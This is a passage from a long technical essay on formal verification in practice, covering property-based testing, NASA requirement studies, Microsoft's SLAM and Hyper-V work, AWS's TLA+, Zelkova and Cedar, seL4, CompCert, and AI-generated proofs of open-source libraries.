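where f is the program. The conditions pre and P correspond to Hoare's precondition and postcondition, but a sample of inputs takes the place of the proof. Here is the specification of the division program as a Hypothesis test:

```
@given(st.integers(0, 100), st.integers(1, 20))
def test_divide(x, y):
    q, r = divide(x, y)
    assert r < y and x == r + y * q
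```

By default, Hypothesis runs the test on 100 pairs of numbers, with x from 0 to 100 and y from 1 to 20. Suppose the programmer wrote the loop's condition as y < r instead of y ≤ r. The program then stops one subtraction too early whenever x is a positive multiple of y. Given 84 and 7, it returns a quotient of 11 and a remainder of 7, and the test fails because 7 is not less than 7. Hypothesis then simplifies the failing input as far as it can and reports x = 1, y = 1.

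The mistake affects 354 of the 2,020 possible pairs, so 100 random draws would almost certainly expose it. The test also catches the four-assignment impostor, because it compares the results with the x and y it supplied. But sampling is unlikely to find an error as rare as the crash in the symbolic execution example. Properties can also be too weak. Naziri and colleagues point out that a sorting function that loses items will still pass a test that only checks whether the output is in order.

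A property need not specify the correct output for any particular input. For example, decoding an encoded message should return the original, whatever encoding is used. The main obstacle is thinking of good properties. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test caught about 50 times as many deliberately planted bugs as the average unit test. But a property-based test checks many examples while a unit test usually checks one, so this overstates the advantage for a given amount of computing.

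### What writing a specification reveals

In the 1990s NASA tried formal methods on requirements that engineers were still revising. Researchers translated parts of the English requirements into formal notation and reported any problems to the engineers. *Formalizing New Navigation Requirements for NASA's Space Shuttle* (Di Vito, 1996) describes one such project, and *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* (Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues) describes three.

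| Requirements | Pages analysed | Person-months | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, satellite navigation | about 110 | not given | 86, of which 11 major |
| Space Station, general fault handling | 18 | 2 | 15, of which 3 major |
| Space Station, communications bus | 15 | 1.5 | 4 major, plus minor ones |
| Cassini probe to Saturn, fault protection | 85 | 12 | 37 |

The Shuttle team proved no theorems. It found most of the 86 problems while writing the specification or preparing to write it, and a type checker for the notation exposed others. Of the 86, 72 were inconsistent interfaces, such as an input missing from a table. Di Vito acknowledged that simpler techniques could have found many of them.

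In the bus study, the researchers asked four people to turn the same long sentence about when to switch devices to their backups into a table of conditions, and no two of the tables had the same meaning.

A model checker then found a worse problem in the bus requirements. Several rules depended on whether the system had tried a certain repair in the previous processing cycle. But the system paused after every repair and acted again only after errors in two consecutive cycles, so this condition would always be false. Easterbrook and colleagues judged the problems found by checking properties to be more serious than those found by writing the specification, and unlikely to have been found so early without formal methods.

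The studies are good evidence that translating requirements into a formal notation exposes real ambiguities, including some that NASA's existing reviews had missed. They are much weaker evidence that translation is the best use of the time. No comparison team spent the same number of months reading the documents carefully. The researchers came from outside the projects and questioned everything, so some of the benefit may have come from having outsiders review the requirements. They also wanted to promote formal methods within NASA, and none of the studies measured costs against benefits in detail. Di Vito called the Shuttle result "anecdotal evidence".

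### Partial specifications for AI-written code

AI has made properties much easier to write. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read 100 popular Python packages, work out what the code was supposed to do and test it with Hypothesis. The agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of the better-scoring reports and judged 56 percent of them valid. One valid report showed that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has none. The agent also reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function also handles an older calendar.

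Naziri and colleagues extended the method to ten large programs, including compilers and databases. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs. Most of the bugs the tests found produced wrong results, which a search for crashes would miss.

The people who wrote those programs had also documented what the programs should do. When AI writes the code, the comments may repeat the code's mistakes, so a test based on the code can pass even when both are wrong. Shukla and colleagues compared two agents on 25 applications that AI had built from written requirements. One agent had to derive properties from the requirements before it saw the code, and the other saw only the code.

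| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

The requirements-first agent was better at finding violations of the intended workflow, while the code-only agent was better at finding inputs the program handled badly. An AI reviewer decided what counted as a bug, and people checked only 25 of the 169 cases. In a separate trial, an agent that took its properties only from the requirements found fewer bugs than one that took them only from the code. Requirements therefore seem to complement the code as a source of tests.

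*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. One AI wrote small functions from short descriptions, and another wrote tests that guided repairs. When the test writer also had a detailed specification, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often, and false alarms fell from 33 percent to none. Part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, because the short descriptions left out rules that the final check enforced, and a test writer without the specification had to guess them. The specification made no difference on problems where the algorithm was the hard part.

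If AI also writes the specification, people still have to check it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a company that sells verification, that AI-written models of an Anthropic software kit led to 16 sets of bug fixes. But they also describe an AI that was supposed to model the database Etcd in TLA+, the language Amazon uses to check its designs, and instead largely reproduced a published model of the general algorithm that Etcd uses. In the same set of tests, leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent on writing valid TLA+ but only about 46 percent on matching the actual code.

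Another of their examples is a Lean theorem with a condition that can never be met. An AI had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, which made 3ˣ = 5 impossible and the translated statement provable.

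## Formal methods inside Microsoft and Amazon Web Services

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have tried most kinds of formal method, from partial checks of a design to full proofs. Some of their projects became routine tools, while others stalled or disappeared.

### How SLAM checks a driver

Device drivers are the programs that let an operating system control hardware such as printers and network cards. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006), in *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, blame driver bugs for 85 percent of Windows XP crashes. One cause was that a driver must obey many rules when it calls Windows functions. For example, it must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. This fragment obeys that rule:

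```
if (x > 0) acquire();
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0) release();
```

Microsoft's SLAM tool proves this without trying every value of x and count. It works on a Boolean program, a simplified copy that keeps the original's branches and calls but has only true-or-false variables.

1. **Abstract.** The first Boolean program records one fact, whether the driver holds the lock. It contains nothing about x, so each `if` may go either way.
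2. **Check.** A model checker explores the Boolean program and finds an error path that skips `acquire` and then calls `release`.
3. **Test the error.** SLAM runs that path symbolically on the real code. It asks a solver for an x that is not above 0 at the first `if` but is above 0 at the second. There is none, so the error is impossible.
4. **Refine.** SLAM adds "x > 0" as a second true-or-false variable and checks again. Both tests now depend on the same variable, and no error path remains.

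If the middle line were `x = x + 1`, the solver would return x = 0 in step 3, and SLAM would report a real bug. The Boolean program allows every path the real driver can take, and usually some extra ones, so a clean result proves that the driver obeys the rule. But the refinement loop may never end, so Microsoft stopped any check that ran longer than 20 minutes.

### From research to a Windows requirement

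Microsoft Research began the SLAM project in early 2000, according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004). The Windows division formed its own team in 2002 to turn SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that this team had to write the rules, simplified stand-ins for the Windows functions that drivers call, and scripts that let a developer run everything with one command.

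A senior manager complained early on that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team responded with guidelines that let others write them. The version released with Windows 7 in 2009 had more than 200 rules. Verification experts had written 60 of them, and software engineers and summer interns wrote or revised the rest. One set of rules covered thousands of drivers, so each rule was worth far more than the effort of writing it. Microsoft also wrote rules for a new driver interface while still designing it, and tried to simplify any part whose rules were awkward to express.

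Early versions of SLAM raised too many false alarms. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) compared the old and new engines by checking 69 drivers against 83 rules, for a total of 5,727 checks. The false-alarm rate fell from 25.7 percent to under 4 percent for the older type of driver, and was under 0.05 percent for the newer type. These rates are shares of all checks, including those that ran out of time. A developer would care more about the share of warnings that were wrong, which the SLAM retrospective puts at 10 percent for older drivers and 2 percent for newer ones. Work on the new engine also showed that the old one had sometimes wrongly reported a rule as proved.

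Microsoft required its own Windows 7 drivers to pass SDV. Although SDV ran after all the other tools, it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, and Microsoft fixed them all. The company had no reliable figures for other companies' drivers. SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and the largest driver in one test of 100 had about 30,000. SLAM also did not check for errors that arise when parts of a driver run at the same time.

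### Hyper-V, Dafny and Project Everest

Microsoft's attempt to verify Hyper-V was much more ambitious. Hyper-V is a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart. From 2007, Microsoft and German partners set out to prove that its roughly 100,000 lines of C and assembly were correct. They annotated the C code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and a tool called VCC turned the annotated code into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. By 2009 they had verified a few hundred functions, roughly a fifth of the code. The project ended in 2010 without a complete proof.

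Dafny took a different approach by building the annotations into a new programming language. Rustan Leino, who had worked on ESC/Java, designed it at Microsoft Research. Here is Hoare's division program in Dafny:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures r < y && x == r + y * q
{
  r := x;  q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q
  { r := r - y;  q := q + 1; }
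}
```

The programmer still has to supply the loop invariant, but Dafny uses Z3 to construct the rest of the proof, and it proves that the loop ends. Dafny rejects the four-assignment impostor because a method cannot change its inputs x and y. Dafny later became more important at Amazon, which Leino joined in 2017.

In 2016, Microsoft Research and academic partners began Project Everest to replace the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic, with verified code. The complete replacement never came into general use, but several parts did. Firefox adopted some of Everest's verified cryptography in 2017, and the Linux kernel and Python later adopted more. Everest also produced EverParse, which generates parsers (code that reads incoming data) and proofs that these parsers accept only well-formed messages and never read outside them.

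Microsoft put EverParse parsers into Hyper-V's network switch to check packets arriving from virtual machines. Verifying all of Hyper-V had been too much work, but verifying the code that first handles untrusted packets was feasible, and attackers are especially likely to target that code.

### TLA+ and the 35-step bug

Amazon's use of formal methods began with Chris Newcombe, an engineer who was unhappy with the quality of systems he had designed but assumed that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. Zave's discovery of the flaws in Chord changed his mind. He tried Alloy, but it could not easily describe the data structures he needed, so he settled on TLA+, a language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport.

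A TLA+ model describes a system's design rather than its code. Suppose a system stores data on a main machine and a backup. Each variable in the model starts at 0, except `up`, which is true while the main machine is working.

```
Write == up /\ primary' = 1 /\ acked' = 1 /\ UNCHANGED <<backup, up>>
Copy  == up /\ backup' = primary /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, acked, up>>
Crash == up /\ up' = FALSE /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, backup, acked>>
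Safe  == acked = 1 => (up /\ primary = 1) \/ backup = 1
```

The first three lines are the possible steps. The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Write` saves the data on the main machine and sends the customer confirmation that it is safe. The property to check, `Safe`, is that at least one working machine has the data if the store has sent this confirmation. The model checker TLC tries the steps in every order and finds that `Write` followed by `Crash` breaks the property. The fix is to send the confirmation only after `Copy`.

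*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, published in 2015, describes a bug in DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in 2012. The database's designer had already tested it under simulated network failures and written informal proofs that exposed several mistakes. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, the TLA+ model checker, TLC, found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. The bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. AWS's engineers had often seen equally complicated sequences, even though they seem very unlikely.

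In another case, a subtle bug had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the fix the team had reviewed did not work.

By 2015, seven Amazon teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and his colleagues had promoted it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", at first avoiding the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" because engineers considered formal methods impractical. According to an AWS (2023) talk, the company's code repositories contained more than 100 TLA+ models.

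The 2015 article says that engineers at every level learned TLA+ in two to three weeks. But *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 review by Brooker and Desai, says that many engineers struggled with it as it spread beyond the first teams. The early users were probably unusually keen, since some learned it on evenings and weekends. AWS therefore also adopted P, a language that describes a system as a set of machines exchanging messages, which is closer to how AWS programmers already think. The S3 team used P when it changed Amazon's file-storage service so that reading a file always returned the latest version.

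Verifying a design in either language proves nothing about the running code. When engineers asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design, the 2015 answer was "we do not know". Since 2023, AWS has partly addressed this with PObserve, which compares the logs of a running system with its P model. It can catch a mismatch that occurs but cannot rule out others.

Brooker and Desai describe a second limit. Sometimes a brief overload makes customers' programs retry their requests, and the retries keep the system overloaded long after the original cause is gone. Every step may follow the design, leaving no broken rule for a model checker to find. AWS uses simulations to study these failures, which are among the main causes of cloud outages.

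### Zelkova and access policies

AWS customers write policies that say who may do what with their data, and a mistake can expose private files to the whole internet. Zelkova, which AWS built to find such mistakes, turns policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give an example with two policies for reading a university course's files:

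- **Policy X.** Students may read the exam. Teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers.
- **Policy Y.** Everyone may read every file, except that students may not read the answers.

With p for the person and r for the file, the policies become:

X: (p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y: (r is a course file) ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = answers)

To check whether Y is too permissive, Zelkova uses a solver to search for a request that Y allows but X forbids. One example is a stranger's request to read the class roster. If no such request existed, that would prove that Y is no more permissive than X. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova resolved 99 percent of questions in under 160 milliseconds.

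AWS grew from about a thousand solver queries a day to a billion a day by 2022. This growth depended on customers not having to write specifications. One service built on Zelkova lists the outsiders who can reach each resource, and the customer decides whether that access is intended. Other services run Zelkova automatically whenever a policy changes, so not all of the billion daily queries are checks that someone chose to run.

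At this scale, slow solvers became a problem. If they take too long, AWS treats the data as public and blocks access as a precaution, which could lock customers out of a system that worked the day before. AWS therefore runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. When a newer version of one solver proved slower on some queries, AWS added it and kept the old one.

### The S3 storage node

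AWS wanted to check the actual code of ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks. The program had more than 40,000 lines of Rust and changed constantly, so full proof seemed impractical. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a less laborious approach. The team wrote small reference models that behave as ShardStore should, but without accounting for speed or disks. For example, the model for one complicated index was a simple lookup table. The models totaled 450 lines, about 1 percent of the program's size.

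Property-based tests then ran random sequences of operations on the program and the model and compared the results. Other tests added simulated crashes, after which the model allowed only certain recent changes to disappear. For overlapping operations, the team used model checkers that try different orders of events. One found that a clean-up task could delete newly written data just before another task recorded where the data were.

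The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching customers, though two of these were mistakes in the reference models. Two experts worked on the project full time for nine months and a third for three months, a total of 21 person-months. The models and checks were about 20 percent of the program's size, whereas fully verified storage systems had needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code.

The tests missed one bug because their cache, the memory that holds recently used data, was so large that the code for handling data missing from it almost never ran. A human reviewer found the bug, and the tests also found it after the team made the cache smaller.

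Bornholt and colleagues wrote their first models in specialist languages such as Alloy, then switched to Rust so that ShardStore's engineers, who had no experience with formal methods, could maintain them. By 2021, those engineers had made the most recent edits to 18 percent of the checking code. A third of them had written new models or checks, according to slides for a talk, *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*.

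### Cedar and verified authorization

Cedar is a language for writing access policies that AWS released in 2023. It rejects a request unless a policy permits it and none forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS combined proof with testing. The developers wrote a simple version of Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one. They used Rust to write the version that customers use, then ran both versions on millions of random inputs a day and investigated any difference in the results.

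| | Lines |
|---|---|
| Lean model | 1,673 |
| Lean proofs | 5,714 |
| Rust program, without tests | 15,693 |

The proof work exposed four bugs, all in the part of Cedar that checks policies for type errors. One could make the checker run forever, and testing would have been unlikely to reveal it. Random testing found 21 more bugs, including several in components that had no Lean model. The developers considered proving the Rust code directly but judged the available tools too limited, so they still rely on tests to check that the Rust code matches the proved model.

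Some of the proofs also helped with speed. According to *Cedar* (2024), one shows that Cedar can safely ignore policies irrelevant to a request, a shortcut that made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average in one set of experiments.

The first version of the model was in Dafny. The Cedar developers retired it in March 2024 because Lean was better suited to proofs about a whole language. Brooker and Desai's review still describes the Dafny version.

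AWS went further with the engine that decides whether to grant requests to its own services. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers rebuilt the engine in Dafny and compiled it into readable Java. Before the switch, they checked the specification against the old engine's behaviour on 10¹⁵ samples from real use. Customers depend on the existing behaviour of an established service, so an engine proved correct against a tidier specification could still have broken their systems.

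### Checking AI answers and actions

In August 2025 AWS released Automated Reasoning checks, which apply the same kind of solver to the output of chatbots. A customer uploads a document such as a company's leave policy, and the service uses AI to translate it into logical rules. Suppose that only employees with at least 12 months' service may take parental leave. With L for "may take leave" and m for months of service, the rule is

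L ⇒ m ≥ 12

If a chatbot tells someone who has worked for eight months that they qualify, the service translates the answer into L and m = 8. The solver finds that these contradict the rule, and the service reports the answer as invalid.

AWS advertises accuracy of up to 99 percent. The solver's reasoning is reliable, but AI does both translations, and a wrong translation can let a false answer pass. The method also works only for questions that the customer's document answers.

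AWS now controls AI agents' actions in a similar way. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a system that intercepts agents' requests to use tools and checks each one against Cedar policies. It blocks all requests by default. Customers can write rules in plain English, which AI translates into Cedar. AWS uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

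The check happens outside the AI model, so nobody has to prove anything about the model itself. In a security blog post, AWS argues that this approach can scale only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Policies clearly are easier to reason about, but they control only requests that pass through the checkpoint, and an agent may still do harm with actions the policy allows.

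### What made projects last

The projects that spread mostly checked narrow properties. SDV enforced a list of rules and Zelkova compared policies, whereas the Hyper-V team tried to prove a large program fully correct. Narrowness was not essential, though. AWS's authorization engine got a much fuller specification, perhaps because it is a small part of the company's software and almost everything else depends on it.

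Each successful project also had an owner with an expensive problem, such as driver crashes at Microsoft or the risk of losing customers' data at AWS. Newcombe could not persuade his colleagues to try TLA+ until DynamoDB needed it. At AWS, formal methods sometimes lowered costs as well as reducing bugs. Brooker and Desai report that modelling a database protocol showed how to commit a change in one and a half round trips of messages instead of two. In another project, a proof in HOL Light let engineers safely use optimisations that made an encryption method up to 94 percent faster on one Amazon processor.

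Researchers who worked closely with product teams could learn what engineers would tolerate. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* recommends that verifiers supply a fix with each bug they report, and that proofs rerun automatically whenever the code changes. AWS has continued to hire leading researchers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, works in its automated reasoning group (Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026).

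Most of this evidence comes from employees describing their own projects, and companies rarely publish papers about tools that nobody used. We therefore can't tell how many failed projects also had narrow properties, motivated owners and good automation. One abandoned project we do know about is Code Contracts, which Microsoft released in 2010 to let .NET programmers write preconditions and postconditions and check them with a tool. Newer versions of .NET do not support it, and Microsoft suggests using a type-system feature that tracks missing values instead.

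Microsoft dropped even SDV from the driver kit for the 2024 release of Windows 11 and now directs developers to CodeQL, which searches code for suspicious patterns but does not try to prove their absence. Narrow rules, a motivated owner, a dedicated product team and push-button automation kept SDV in use for more than fifteen years, but Microsoft eventually accepted a tool with weaker guarantees. The company still pursues proof, but SymCrypt, the library that engineers are verifying in Lean, is a smaller and more stable target than thousands of drivers.

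## Complete proofs of real programs, from seL4 to proofs written by AI

The first programs to be proved fully correct were also small and stable. From the late 1980s, a few teams proved complete programs correct, and some of their proofs also covered the processor that ran the program. Such proofs took experts years of work until 2026, when AI systems began producing proofs about existing software in weeks.

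### A verified stack in the 1980s

A proof about source code leaves out the compiler, the operating system and the processor, and an error in any of them can still make the program go wrong. In *Toward Verified Execution Environments*, Bevier, Hunt and Young (1987) planned to prove all three correct for one small computer system. They limited programs to seven kinds of statement from Gypsy, a language designed for proof. A verified compiler would translate each program for the FM8501, a simple processor that they described down to its logic gates.

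Each layer needed a theorem of the same form. For every legal starting state s and number of steps n, there had to be some k such that

upper(s, n) = up(lower(down(s), k))

Here "down" translates a state into the terms of the layer below, and "up" translates it back. The number k can differ from n because one statement may take several machine instructions. The UCLA group had used a similar equation for its kernel. In the Gypsy plan, the lower layer of one theorem was the upper layer of the next, so the theorems formed a chain. If the gates implement the machine instructions, and the instructions implement Gypsy, then the gates implement Gypsy.

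The group had just begun the compiler proof in 1987. By 1989 it had linked a verified compiler, assembler and processor design, using Boyer and Moore's prover throughout. It also verified a small operating-system kernel but did not connect it to the rest. The stack was too limited for everyday work because its language had no parallel tasks and only simple data types.

### seL4, from specification to binary

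In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian laboratory, completed the first full proof that the code of a general-purpose operating-system kernel was correct. Their kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which provides only basic services such as dividing up memory, sharing processor time and passing messages. Like PSOS, it controls access with capabilities.

The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel. They differ in how much detail they give about each job, such as choosing which task to run next.

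| Description | How it chooses the next task |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any task that is ready |
| Executable specification | Pick the first task in the highest-priority queue that isn't empty |
| C code | Follow pointers through the linked lists that store the queues |
| Binary | Carry out the machine instructions that the compiler produced |

The team proved that a lower layer never does anything the layer above forbids. They could not prove that neighbouring layers always do the same thing, because the abstract specification leaves open which ready task to pick. A lower layer can take the first task in a queue, since the specification allows any ready task.

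The team used Isabelle to prove the links between the C code and the abstract specification. For one family of ARM processors, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein later added the link to the binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. Their tools translated the C code and the binary into logic, and SMT solvers checked that each C function matched its counterpart in the binary. Users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler.

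The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Roughly nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team had already tested the C code, but the proof exposed another 144 bugs.

Like every proof, this one has assumptions. The original version assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were correct. It therefore doesn't rule out hardware flaws like Meltdown, which let programs read memory that the processor should have protected.

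Researchers later proved that seL4 enforces security policies. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, if program A's only right over program B is to send it messages, A can change only B's message buffer and thread state, such as whether B is waiting. The team also proved a form of noninterference, which covers hidden storage channels inside the kernel. The proof does not cover timing channels, one of the problems that defeated the designers of the 1980s.

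### CompCert and six years of random tests

A compiler bug can break a program whose source code is correct. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy's group in France developed from the mid-2000s, has a Rocq proof that rules out such errors in its main stages. Roughly, if a C program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it, the resulting code does only what the C program could have done. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes in large-scale verification. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

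The developers saved some work by proving checkers correct instead of algorithms. For example, CompCert could use an unverified routine to assign a program's variables to a processor's few registers, then run a verified check that no two variables needed at the same time shared a register. A bad assignment would stop the compilation but could not lead to wrong code.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published an independent test of C compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, ran each one through several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

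The group found errors in CompCert too, but none in its verified parts. Some were in the unproved code that reads C programs. Two more arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The group then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code. This is unusually good evidence for the practical value of proof, because outsiders searched hard for errors and could compare the results with the same tool's results for ordinary compilers.

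### HACMS and the helicopter

Most systems are too large to verify completely. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether a verified kernel could protect a vehicle that ran mostly unverified software. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional attackers working for DARPA gained enough control of the original version to crash it or send it anywhere.

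Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. They worked in stages.

1. They ran the existing software, including its Linux operating system, inside a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the software into separate compartments with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as the code that handles encrypted commands, to run directly on seL4. Much of the new code was in a type-safe language.
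4. They left the camera software in its own Linux compartment, on the assumption that attackers would get into it.

In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight. The red team had all the code and documentation, and full control of the camera's compartment. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. An attacker in that compartment could at worst send false data, which the mission software checked.

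The comparison with 2013 does not isolate the effect of the proof, because the engineers also separated components and rewrote code. An unverified kernel with the same layout might have survived the same attack, but verification gave better grounds for relying on the separation. Most of the people who did the rebuilding were not formal methods specialists. The kernel's developers say that others could now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, which is plausible only because the expensive kernel proof already existed.

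### Why proofs stayed small

The seL4 team spent 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of C, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. That is no faster than the two to six lines estimated for specialists in the 1980s, although the seL4 proof was much stronger and the total includes the time spent building tools. At the same rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. It could take far more, because verification effort sometimes grows exponentially with size, according to Klein.

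Changing the code also required more proof work. When the seL4 team added a feature that made up less than 5 percent of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year. Full proofs therefore made sense mainly for small, slowly changing programs that a lot of other software relied on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

Langley argues in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that language models could remove much of this effort. People had to keep proofs tidy so that they could repair them after each change, but AI can repair or replace an untidy one. Kleppmann had predicted in *Prediction* (2025) that making proofs easier to produce would let people verify much more software. AI has also increased the demand for proof, because programmers understand less of their own software when AI writes it, as Gavran points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years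 Later* (2026).

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that passes arbitrary data to the library. For cJSON, a small library that reads and writes the JSON data format, a simplified version looks like this:

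```
int test(const char *data, size_t size) {
  if (size == 0 || data[size-1] != 0) return 0;
  cJSON *json = cJSON_Parse(data);
  if (json == NULL) return 0;      // not valid JSON
  free(cJSON_Print(json));
  cJSON_Delete(json);
  return 0;
}
```

The corresponding theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

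The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads the data format XML.

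The guarantee has several conditions:

- **The machine.** The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and they assume that Linux and the hardware behave as modelled.
- **The program.** Each one runs a single thread, contains all its library code in one file and has a fixed memory budget.
- **The entry point.** A library may have other functions that the fuzz test never calls.
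- **The version.** Where Claude had to fix a bug first, users of the old code get no protection from the proof.

Nor do the 239 proofs amount to a success rate. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove.

### Signal, glibc and Python

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard library, glibc. Leip's team used AI and human experts to build a Lean model of x86, the processor design in most desktop computers and servers. They proved a security property of a complete glibc program, from launch to exit.

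The x86 model is harder to work with because glibc contains elaborate, highly optimised code. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the processor Leip's team chose, while the equivalent routine in the simpler library compiled for RISC-V has 14. The theorem also assumes the exact type of processor the team chose, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

Google DeepMind tried to prove richer properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, as compiled for ARM processors. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. One AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of other agents wrote 6.5 million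 lines of Lean proof.

The Signal verification took four weeks, according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) says the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through timing, for example) among the things the proof excludes.

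In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI copy C functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. Each copy first had to match the original on tens of thousands of test inputs. By November 9, a second AI agent had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But only testing links the copies to the code that people run, so the proofs do not cover CPython directly.

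### Correct programs and programs that don't crash

An impostor like the division program is possible here too. If somebody replaced `cJSON_Parse` with a function that always returns NULL, meaning that the input is not valid JSON, the test would exit normally on every input. The no-crash theorem would therefore be true of a library that cannot read anything.

We could strengthen the test by checking that printing a value and reading it back gives the same value. The useless parser would still pass, because it never reaches the printing step. A full correctness proof needs a definition of which texts are valid JSON and what value each one represents.

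Claude could prove more when a definition already existed. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, correctly implements the published standard for the format. The same project generated an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. Python has no precise official definition, so the researchers also compared the interpreter with CPython on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. A proof against the formal description could not have revealed any of them.

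### The specification bottleneck

Klein identifies four ways verification can go wrong. People may mistranslate their requirements, the intended design or the real system into logic, or the proof may be incorrect. A sound checker rules out only an incorrect proof.

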